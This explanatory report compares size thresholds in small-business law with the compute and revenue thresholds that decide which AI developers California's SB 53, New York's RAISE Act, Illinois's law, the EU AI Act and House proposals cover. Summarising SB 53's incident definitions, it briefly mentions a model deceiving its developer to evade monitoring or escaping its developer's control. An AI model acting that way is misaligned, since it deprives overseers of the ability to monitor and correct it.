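# Size thresholds in small-business law and the exemption of small developers from AI safety rules

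## What the law counts as a small firm

Most countries treat small companies differently from large ones. A small company may skip an audit, file shorter accounts or pay a lower fee for a patent. Governments usually decide which companies qualify by setting a threshold on something they can measure, such as staff or yearly sales. Companies below the threshold are called small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs, and many governments divide them further into micro, small and medium.

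Legislators have recently written thresholds into AI laws too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, covers only developers that use more than a certain amount of computation to train a model, and it imposes its heaviest duties only on those whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Its drafters had little experience of AI regulation to draw on. Many countries have decades of experience with small-business law, but how much of it applies to AI depends partly on what the older thresholds measure.

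### What a firm gains by being below the line

The largest benefit a small firm can get is a full exemption from a duty. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a company that qualifies as small does not need an audit (a check of its books by an outside accountant), with exceptions for certain kinds of company and some members of groups. Often the law only reduces the duty. The same small company must still prepare annual accounts, but with fewer disclosures than a large company makes. Unlike a full exemption, a lighter duty still requires some work from the firm and gives the authorities some information.

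The UK government is now extending both kinds of relief. Draft regulations, *The Companies and Partnerships (Strategic Report Exemptions etc.)* (2027), would free most medium-sized private companies from the strategic report, a yearly account of a company's business and its main risks. In *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade justifies the relief by saying that small firms often lack the staff for the paperwork, and gives the example of small cafe chains that spend thousands of pounds on reports. The department expects the wider exemption and the abolition of a second document, the directors' report, to save about £230 million a year in total.

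Some laws give small firms more time to comply. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive required companies with 250 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels by December 2021, and gave companies with 50 to 249 workers two more years. Other laws charge small firms less. The US patent office takes 60% off most of its fees for small applicants.

In the EU, small firms can also receive state aid at higher rates than large ones, and some funding is open only to them, according to *SME definition* by Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency. India's central ministries and state-owned companies must buy a quarter of what they procure each year from micro and small enterprises. In 2023–24 the share was nearly 44%, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2025-26* (2025). The same budget doubled the state's guarantee on loans to such firms, to 100 million rupees. A growing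 company can therefore lose substantial benefits when it passes the size limits. When India raised its limits in 2025, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that firms could now expand and invest while keeping their existing benefits.

### How the definitions differ

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* sets the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). An SME employs fewer than 250 people and meets at least one of two financial limits, a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. Turnover is a year's sales excluding value added tax, and the balance sheet total is the value of a company's assets in its accounts. The Commission called headcount the main criterion. It decided against turnover as the only financial test because companies that trade and distribute goods have,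 by the nature of their business, higher sales than manufacturers.

The European Commission's recommendation defining SMEs is not binding by itself, but it matters because EU laws and aid programmes refer to it. National governments may set lower ceilings for their own schemes, and outside state aid they may use headcount alone. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) adds a tier for firms that have outgrown the SME definition but employ fewer than 750 people and stay within higher financial ceilings, including a turnover ceiling of €150 million.

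The UK uses much the same three measures but combines them differently. Under *Companies qualifying as medium-sized* in the Companies Act, a company is medium-sized if it meets any two of three conditions: turnover of at most £54 million, a balance sheet total of at most £27 million, and at most 250 employees. A company with 3,000 employees can therefore be medium-sized if its turnover and balance sheet total are low enough. *The Companies (Accounts and Reports) (Amendment and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2024* raised the two money limits by half, from £36 million and £18 million, and left the employee limit unchanged. The money limits may change again, since "rationalising thresholds and exemptions" is among the aims of *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade that closed on 30 November 2026.

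India classifies firms by turnover and by investment in plant, machinery and equipment, not by number of staff, and a firm must be under both ceilings. A notification by the Ministry of Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises (2025) doubled the turnover ceilings and multiplied the investment ceilings by two and a half, with effect from 1 April 2025. The Reserve Bank of India's *Credit flow to Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises Sector* (2020) explains how the test works. A firm that crosses either ceiling moves up a category, but it moves down only once it is below both. Sales abroad do not count towards turnover, and land, buildings and furniture do not count towards investment. An Indian software company that sells only to foreign customers and owns little equipment could therefore have very large sales and still be a micro enterprise.

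The EU, the UK and India each have three tiers, with these ceilings:

| | Micro | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: staff, and either turnover or balance sheet | under 10 staff; €2m for either | under 50 staff; €10m for either | under 250 staff; €50m turnover or €43m balance sheet |
| UK: any two of turnover, balance sheet, employees | £1m; £500,000; 10 | £15m; £7.5m; 50 | £54m; £27m; 250 |
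| India: both investment and turnover | ₹25m; ₹100m | ₹250m; ₹1bn | ₹1.25bn; ₹5bn |

Singapore has one tier and a much looser test. Since April 2011, a business there has been an SME if it has either annual sales of at most S$100 million or at most 200 employees. SPRING Singapore, then the government agency for enterprise development, set out the change in *New SME Definition and Launch of New Online Tools and E-Services* (2011). By its count, 99.3% of the country's enterprises would qualify. SMU Academy's *Help Centre*, a page for companies seeking training subsidies from a Singapore university, still gives the same thresholds.

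The United States has no single line either, because the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms, sets a separate limit for each industry. Some limits are in employees and others in annual receipts. Bureauify's *SBA Small Business Size Standards*, a reference page for government contractors, lists limits of $34.0 million in receipts for custom computer programming and $25.5 million for engineering services. A company with $30 million in receipts therefore counts as small when bidding for a programming contract but not for an engineering one. These standards took effect in March 2023 and remain current, according to GovContractFinder's *Small business size standards*. Under the federal rule reproduced in PocketLaw's *Small Business Size Standards by NAICS Industry*, each limit applies to a company together with its affiliates (companies under common control).

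Until 2015 a company in South Korea could qualify as small by its number of workers or by its capital. The government then made average annual sales over three years the main test, with ceilings that initially ranged from 40 billion to 150 billion won depending on the industry.

### "And", "or" and the passage of time

Two laws can use the same measures and the same numbers and still cover very different sets of firms, depending on whether a firm must meet every limit or only one. India's test requires a firm to meet every limit, so each added measure takes some firms out of the small category, while each measure added to a test like Singapore's lets more firms in because a firm has to meet only one limit. In Singapore, a commodity trader with ten employees and billions in sales counts as small because of its headcount, and a cleaning company with 3,000 employees and S$60 million in sales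 counts as small because of its turnover. The EU's definition requires a firm to meet a staff limit and at least one of two financial limits. The UK's rule, which requires a firm to meet two limits out of three, is looser than a test that requires all of them and stricter than a test that requires only one.

Size also changes from year to year, and a firm near a ceiling could cross it several times in a decade. Under the Commission's 2003 recommendation, a firm's status changes, in either direction, only if it is on the other side of the ceiling for two consecutive accounting periods. A firm that has had 240 staff for years stays an SME if it has 260 for one year and then 245, but not if it has 260 and then 270. A new company with no approved accounts uses a good-faith estimate made during its first year.

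The UK has an equivalent rule. A company that qualified as medium-sized last year, and met the conditions that year, keeps the status this year even if it no longer meets them. India instead gave firms a grace period. Under the 2020 rules, a firm that moved up a category kept its old status until one year after the end of the year in which it registered.

### What each measure captures

Headcount is easy to understand and changes slowly. It also gives some idea of how many people a firm can spare for paperwork, which may be why the Commission ranked it first among its criteria. But the number depends on who counts as staff. The EU counts part-time and part-year workers as fractions of a full-time worker, includes owners who manage the firm, and leaves out apprentices and time on parental leave. The UK counts everyone with an employment contract in each month and takes the average. A business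 with 80 half-time employees therefore has 40 staff under the EU's rules and 80 under the UK's.

Both methods count little beyond the people on the payroll. A company that contracts out its call centre, warehouse and cleaning has fewer staff than a rival that does this work itself, even if both sell the same goods in the same quantities. Similarly, when software replaces thirty clerks, the firm becomes smaller by headcount while its output stays the same.

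Turnover measures a firm's sales, whether people or machines do the work, and tax authorities already collect the figure. But it is a poor guide to how much the firm has left to spend. A fuel wholesaler that buys for €98 million and sells for €100 million has the same turnover as a consultancy that sells €100 million of advice, but the wholesaler has only €2 million to cover staff, rent and the cost of any new rule. A single ceiling for all industries treats the two firms alike. Setting separate limits by industry, as the SBA does, is one way to avoid this.

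Turnover is also zero until a firm starts to sell, which matters for companies that spend years on research with investors' money, as many drug and technology companies do. Suppose such a company has 200 staff, no sales, little equipment of its own and €300 million in the bank, and no larger company controls it. It is an SME in the EU because it passes on staff and turnover, and it passes two of the UK's three tests for the same reasons. It would qualify in Singapore on either ground. In the United States it would be small in any industry with a receipts limit, and in India, where neither staff nor cash counts, it would be a micro enterprise.

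An asset test does count the €300 million, at least where it covers the whole balance sheet. But it tends to miss service firms such as law practices and design studios, because their value lies mostly in people, who do not appear on a balance sheet. It can also miss property that a firm leases. Before 2011 Singapore classified manufacturers by fixed assets, with a ceiling of S$15 million. SPRING Singapore dropped the test because manufacturers were selling their buildings and equipment and renting them back, which lowered their recorded fixed assets without changing how their factories ran. Software companies today can do something similar by renting servers by the hour, since the rent is recorded as an expense, while servers they owned would be recorded as assets.

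### One firm under four definitions

A hypothetical software company has 40 employees and $90 million in annual sales. It has no parent or subsidiaries, and it has been this size for several years.

A firm with 40 employees and US$90 million in annual sales is an SME in Singapore. Its sales exceed S$100 million, but it qualifies because it has fewer than 200 employees. To use the government's assistance schemes, it would also need at least 30% local ownership. In the United States, the same firm is not small if its industry is custom programming, because the limit for that industry is $34.0 million in sales, regardless of the number of employees.

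In both the EU and the UK, the company's turnover is too high but its headcount is low enough, so whether it qualifies depends on its balance sheet. Balance sheets vary a good deal among software companies. One might pay out its profits every year and own little beyond laptops and unpaid invoices, while another might hold several years of earnings in cash.

| Balance sheet total | EU | UK | US (custom programming) | Singapore |
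|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $8m | small | small | not small | SME |
| about $25m | medium | medium | not small | SME |
| about $80m | not an SME (small mid-cap) | large | not small | SME |

The company in the top row sells $90 million of software a year, but EU law puts it in the same size category as a bakery with a dozen staff because its balance sheet is small.

Its history matters too. If this were the company's first year at $90 million, it would keep its previous status in the EU and the UK until a second year confirmed the change. The SBA averages receipts over a firm's last five full years, so a company with receipts of zero, $5 million, $15 million, $30 million and $90 million in those years would average $28 million and still be small.

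### Training compute

AI laws also use a measure called training compute, which has no counterpart in small-business law. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters a little after each batch, all of which is arithmetic.

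The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The similar-looking FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a speed, and describes a chip. To estimate the training compute of a model, one multiplies the number of chips by the speed that each of them actually sustains and by the length of the training in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain $10^{15}$ operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform

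$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is a little under the $10^{26}$ at which SB 53 begins to apply.

Unlike staff, turnover and assets, which describe a company over a year or at the end of one, training compute describes a single model and doesn't change if the company later grows or shrinks. The software company with 40 employees could exceed $10^{26}$ operations if it rented enough chips, and a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees may never train a model.

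## Which AI developers current laws cover and exempt

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three sort developers first by training compute and then by revenue. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, with a lower threshold, and sets easier terms for small and medium-sized enterprises in a separate part of the law. Two proposals from the US House of Representatives would set their own thresholds and override much of what the states have enacted.

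### California's two tests

Under the first test in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model learns from a broad range of data and can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. A system that can only forecast the weather does not count, however much compute was used to train it.

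Developers usually keep training a model after the first run, for example on samples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for correct ones (reinforcement learning), and California counts that work toward the total. The ten thousand chips in the earlier calculation performed 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Another 16 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips would take the model past 10²⁶ and make its owner a frontier developer. An owner that planned those extra days from the outset would be a frontier developer from the day training began, because the definition covers anyone who intends to use that much computation.

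Under the second test, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so an AI lab that sells nothing is large if a car maker with $30 billion in sales controls it. The revenue of an investor that holds a stake without control does not count.

In California, whether a developer has the heavier duties depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year alone. A lab that earns $100 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 is exempt from those duties throughout 2027 and becomes subject to them in January 2028. The EU requires a firm to be over the SME ceiling two years running before it loses SME status, and the SBA uses a five-year average. California has no similar rule, so a developer with revenue close to $500 million could change status every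 January.

Under SB 53, revenue matters only for companies that have already passed the compute test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under the law. In the law's opening findings, the legislature explained that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

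### What California requires of each group

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

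Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this information would already appear on a good product page, and none of it concerns the model's dangers. A developer can meet this requirement by including the information in a model card, the technical description that usually comes with a release.

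Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises such a risk. Theft of a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

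The whistleblower rules also apply to every frontier developer. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for warning the authorities of a specific and substantial danger or write contracts that forbid such warnings, and it must tell them their rights. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

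A large frontier developer must do all of that and also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects the model's weights, when it brings in outside evaluators and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

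Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also run an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns and give each person who uses it a monthly update.

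SB 53 exempts frontier developers below the revenue threshold from the framework requirement and holds them to a lighter version of the transparency report. Nothing in the law therefore requires them to assess whether their models are dangerous. Their only duties concerning risk are to report safety incidents and not to mislead people about the danger.

Enforcement is also lighter for smaller frontier developers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that fine. The whistleblower rules have more force against small developers, because employees can sue over retaliation themselves and a judge can award their legal fees.

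### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its law soon after enacting it, so many descriptions of it are out of date. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators passed in 2025 applied to models with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

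The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer match California's almost word for word, as do the contents of the transparency report and the safety framework. It differs in a few ways that matter to smaller developers. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI, as is Empire AI, a New York research consortium. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The act has no whistleblower rules.

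Large frontier developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute. California's law has no equivalent provision.

In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Gluck notes that the transparency report requirement applies even to smaller firms that meet the definition of a frontier developer. She does not describe either law as aimed at small developers. Both descriptions are fair, since a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can have little revenue but can hardly have low spending.

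Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two tests. Every frontier developer must provide the transparency report, report incidents within 72 hours, and give whistleblowers protections similar to California's. Large ones must also register and pay fees from the start of 2027, and publish a safety framework from the start of 2028.

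Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

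No other state has enacted this duty, though California and New York considered outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine governance schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how such a requirement was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. A similar requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act before it was signed. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same general pattern as the three enacted laws.

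The Illinois audit resembles the company-law audit from which the UK exempts small companies. But a small British company still has accounts that an auditor could check, whereas a small frontier developer in Illinois is not required to have a safety framework.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | every frontier developer | yes | yes | yes |
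| Incident reports | every frontier developer | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | every frontier developer | yes | no | yes |
| Published safety framework | large only | yes | yes | from 2028 |
| Summaries of risk assessments | large only | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports on internal use | large only | yes | yes | yes |
| Registration and fees | large only | no | yes | yes |
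| Yearly independent audit | large only | no | no | from 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | large only | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

### The EU's lower threshold and its separate terms for small firms

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly what the American laws call foundation models. It applies to companies that put such a model on the EU market, not to those that only train one. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

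Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the open-source relief no longer applies. The provider must then also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks it could cause across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can argue then that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. CSIS judges that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

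These duties apply regardless of revenue. A company with ten employees has the same duties as Google if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Small firms get easier terms elsewhere in the Act, mostly in its rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which it calls high-risk. SMEs can submit simpler technical documentation for these systems and pay assessment fees in proportion to their size. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

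SMEs also face lower maximum fines. For a breach of the high-risk rules, an ordinary company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for an SME is whichever is lower. An SME with a turnover of €10 million could thus be fined at most €300,000. But a separate article on fines for providers of general-purpose models uses the same two figures without an SME rule, so the same firm could be fined up to €15 million over its model. The Act softens this a little. Fines must be proportionate, and the reporting commitments in the codes of practice that help model providers comply must suit each provider's size and capacity.

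The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, grew out of a Commission proposal of November 2025 to simplify the Act. The proposal gave small mid-caps, the tier just above SMEs, the same terms as SMEs on documentation and fines. The original Act let only microenterprises use a simpler form of quality management (the internal procedures a company must keep for a high-risk system), and the proposal extended this option to all SMEs. It did not change the 10²⁵ presumption or add a size test for general-purpose models, so the extra relief was mostly irrelevant to a small company that trains a very large model.

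### Two proposals in the House of Representatives

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer itself. A company is covered only if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If that revenue was above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer.

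The June draft would require large developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. A lab without revenue would therefore lose its state duties without taking on federal ones as a frontier developer, however large its model.

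Obernolte and Trahan then took the rules on frontier models out of the broader draft and introduced them as a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), but it is not law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue condition for its lowest tier, so any company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer again. Two higher tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development, which includes the cost of training, fine-tuning, securing and evaluating models. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10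 billion. Both figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, and the company recalculates them on the first day of each month.

The revenue condition for the large tier is very low because the figures are three-year totals. A lab that earns $17 million a year meets it. Spending therefore determines the tier in nearly all cases. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended this approach in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that the bill's focus on heavy investment in AI research would leave smaller innovators free of red tape. Revenue still matters in extreme cases, since a lab that spends $3 billion on AI in three years and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

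That tier's requirements are stricter than those of its state counterparts. Frontier developers would owe a transparency report and would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights or loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. A small lab that discovers that hackers have copied its model would have to report the theft under the federal bill, but in most cases not under SB 53. The transparency report would also cover any catastrophic-risk assessment the developer made under its safety framework, although only the large tier has to have a framework.

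A large frontier developer would also need the framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. A very large one would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months. Every frontier developer would be subject to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders restricting or suspending any frontier developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

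The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as examples of the kind of statute the bill targets.

### The thresholds side by side

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Some duties apply to | Heavier duties apply to |
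|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | more than 10²⁶ operations | those that also had over $500m revenue in the previous year |
| New York, RAISE Act | in force from 1 January 2027 | more than 10²⁶ operations | those that also had over $500m revenue in the previous year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | in force from 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | more than 10²⁶ operations | those that also had over $500m revenue in the previous year |
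| EU AI Act | model rules in force | general-purpose models, as a guide above 10²³ operations | models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | bill, referred to committee in July 2026 | more than 10²⁶ operations | large: over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months; very large: over $5bn and at least $10bn |
| House draft of June 2026 | discussion draft | more than 10²⁶ operations and over $50m revenue in the previous year | those with over $500m revenue in the previous year |

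### Four developers

Four invented companies illustrate how coverage differs under these thresholds. The first is a research lab with no revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The second is a lab with $400 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The third is a lab with $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The fourth is a retailer with $5 billion in annual revenue that has trained a shopping assistant with 10²⁴ operations. All four models are general-purpose. Each company has had the same revenue for three years, has no affiliates, and offers its model to customers across the United States and the EU. The table applies every provision as if it were already in effect.

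| | No revenue, 3 × 10²⁶ | $400m, 2 × 10²⁶ | $2bn, 5 × 10²⁵ | Retailer, $5bn, 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | basic report, incident reports, whistleblower rules | basic report, incident reports, whistleblower rules | nothing | nothing |
| New York | basic report, incident reports | basic report, incident reports | nothing | nothing |
| Illinois | basic report, incident reports, whistleblower rules | basic report, incident reports, whistleblower rules | nothing | nothing |
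| EU | basic and systemic-risk duties | basic and systemic-risk duties | basic and systemic-risk duties | basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act | transparency and incident reports | the same; also framework, audit and registration if it spent $1bn on AI in 36 months | nothing | nothing |
| June draft | nothing | covered, in the lower tier | nothing | nothing |

State laws do not require either of the two labs with the biggest models to publish a safety framework or assess catastrophic risk, although both have trained models well above the threshold meant to define the frontier. The EU would require both labs to do this work. The lab with no revenue counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise there if it has fewer than 250 staff, but this status helps it very little. Fines for model providers are capped at 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its maximum fine is €15 million.

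The FRONTIER Act could treat the two labs differently. The lab with $400 million a year has $1.2 billion in revenue over 36 months, far above the $50 million condition, so its status depends on whether it has spent $1 billion on AI development. If it has, federal law would require it to undergo a yearly audit, which no state law does. The lab with no revenue would avoid the audit even if it had spent more.

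The $2 billion lab has four times the revenue that makes a frontier developer large, but no duties under the American laws, because its model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier developer. If its next model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, California would immediately require a safety framework, risk summaries and reports on internal use, since the lab has met the revenue test for years. In the EU, it already has the same duties as the two labs with larger models.

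The retailer's size makes no difference to its duties anywhere. It must provide the EU's basic documentation because its assistant is a general-purpose model that customers use. It would have no such duties for a program that only predicts grocery demand. But its revenue would matter if it bought the lab with no revenue. The two companies would then be affiliates with $5 billion in annual revenue, and the lab would become a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois without having changed its model or hired anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, their combined revenue of $15 billion over 36 months would be enough for the highest tier, so their tier would depend on whether the two had spent $1 billion or $10 billion on AI.

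## The case for exempting small developers by revenue

California's legislature wanted SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Read literally, the phrase justifies only the compute test, which already leaves those companies out. The revenue test helps companies that have trained a very large model but have modest sales. The argument for sparing them too is mostly that writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, and so takes a larger share of the small company's money.

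### How SB 53 got its revenue test

In early July 2025 the bill covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. From 2027 the state attorney general could revise that definition, but could not extend it to "less well-resourced developers" without a new statute.

The $100 million figure came from the AI company Anthropic. Its paper *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) proposed disclosure rules for only the largest developers, to avoid "burdening the startup ecosystem" and small developers whose models carried little risk. It suggested, as examples, a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and asked start-ups for their views.

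Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the revenue figure but not the spending one. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for its 16 July hearing, credits the revenue figure to Anthropic and says the change would avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The committee also presented revenue as a remedy for the weaknesses of compute thresholds. The governor's expert working group had concluded in June that training compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. But its report also cautioned against thresholds based on general facts about a company, partly because small companies can build powerful models.

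At this stage the bill had a single tier, so the revenue test would have fully exempted a developer with $90 million in revenue.

In September the threshold rose to $500 million. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not say who had wanted the higher threshold. Three trade associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the size test itself, writing that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size".

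The September amendments also created the lower tier, which gave some small developers more duties than before. A company with $300 million in revenue went from the full set of duties to the basic ones, while a company with $50 million went from none to the basic ones.

Anthropic supported the final bill, although its own revenue was well above the exemption's threshold. In its letter to the committee, it argued that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". It praised the exemption again when describing its compliance plans. Outside the industry, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, welcomes the law's narrow scope because it leaves room for experiment.

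Anthropic (2026) has since returned to the spending test that the committee left out. It recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This proposal would cover a lab that exceeds the compute threshold and has a $2 billion research budget but no sales, while California's heavier duties do not apply to it.

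### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Some costs of complying with a rule grow with the business. A developer that must investigate every report of misuse will have more to investigate with ten million users than with ten thousand. Other costs hardly change. The developer has to write the safety framework, run the anonymous reporting channel and test whether the model can help make a biological weapon, and that test takes the same effort whether the model has one customer or a million.

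Suppose that these fixed duties cost $5 million a year. The figure is only for illustration.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $100 million (July threshold) | 5% |
| $500 million (final threshold) | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |

Suppose that the smallest and the largest of these companies both make 8 cents of profit on every dollar of sales before compliance costs. The company with $50 million in sales makes $4 million, pays $5 million for compliance and loses $1 million. The company with $5 billion in sales makes $400 million and keeps $395 million after paying the same amount. The smaller company has to raise its prices, find more investors or leave the market, while the rule barely affects its larger rival. A uniform rule can therefore protect established companies from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

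The same arithmetic is a reason for raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the committee did not offer it. A company just above the higher threshold pays 1% of its revenue instead of 5%.

Revenue can understate what an AI lab can pay, because many labs rely on investors' money. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $56 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told the committee that the companies the bill covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. For a lab that spends $200 million on a model and sells $50 million of services, $5 million is 10% of revenue but 2.5% of the training budget.

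### When the theory recommends an exemption

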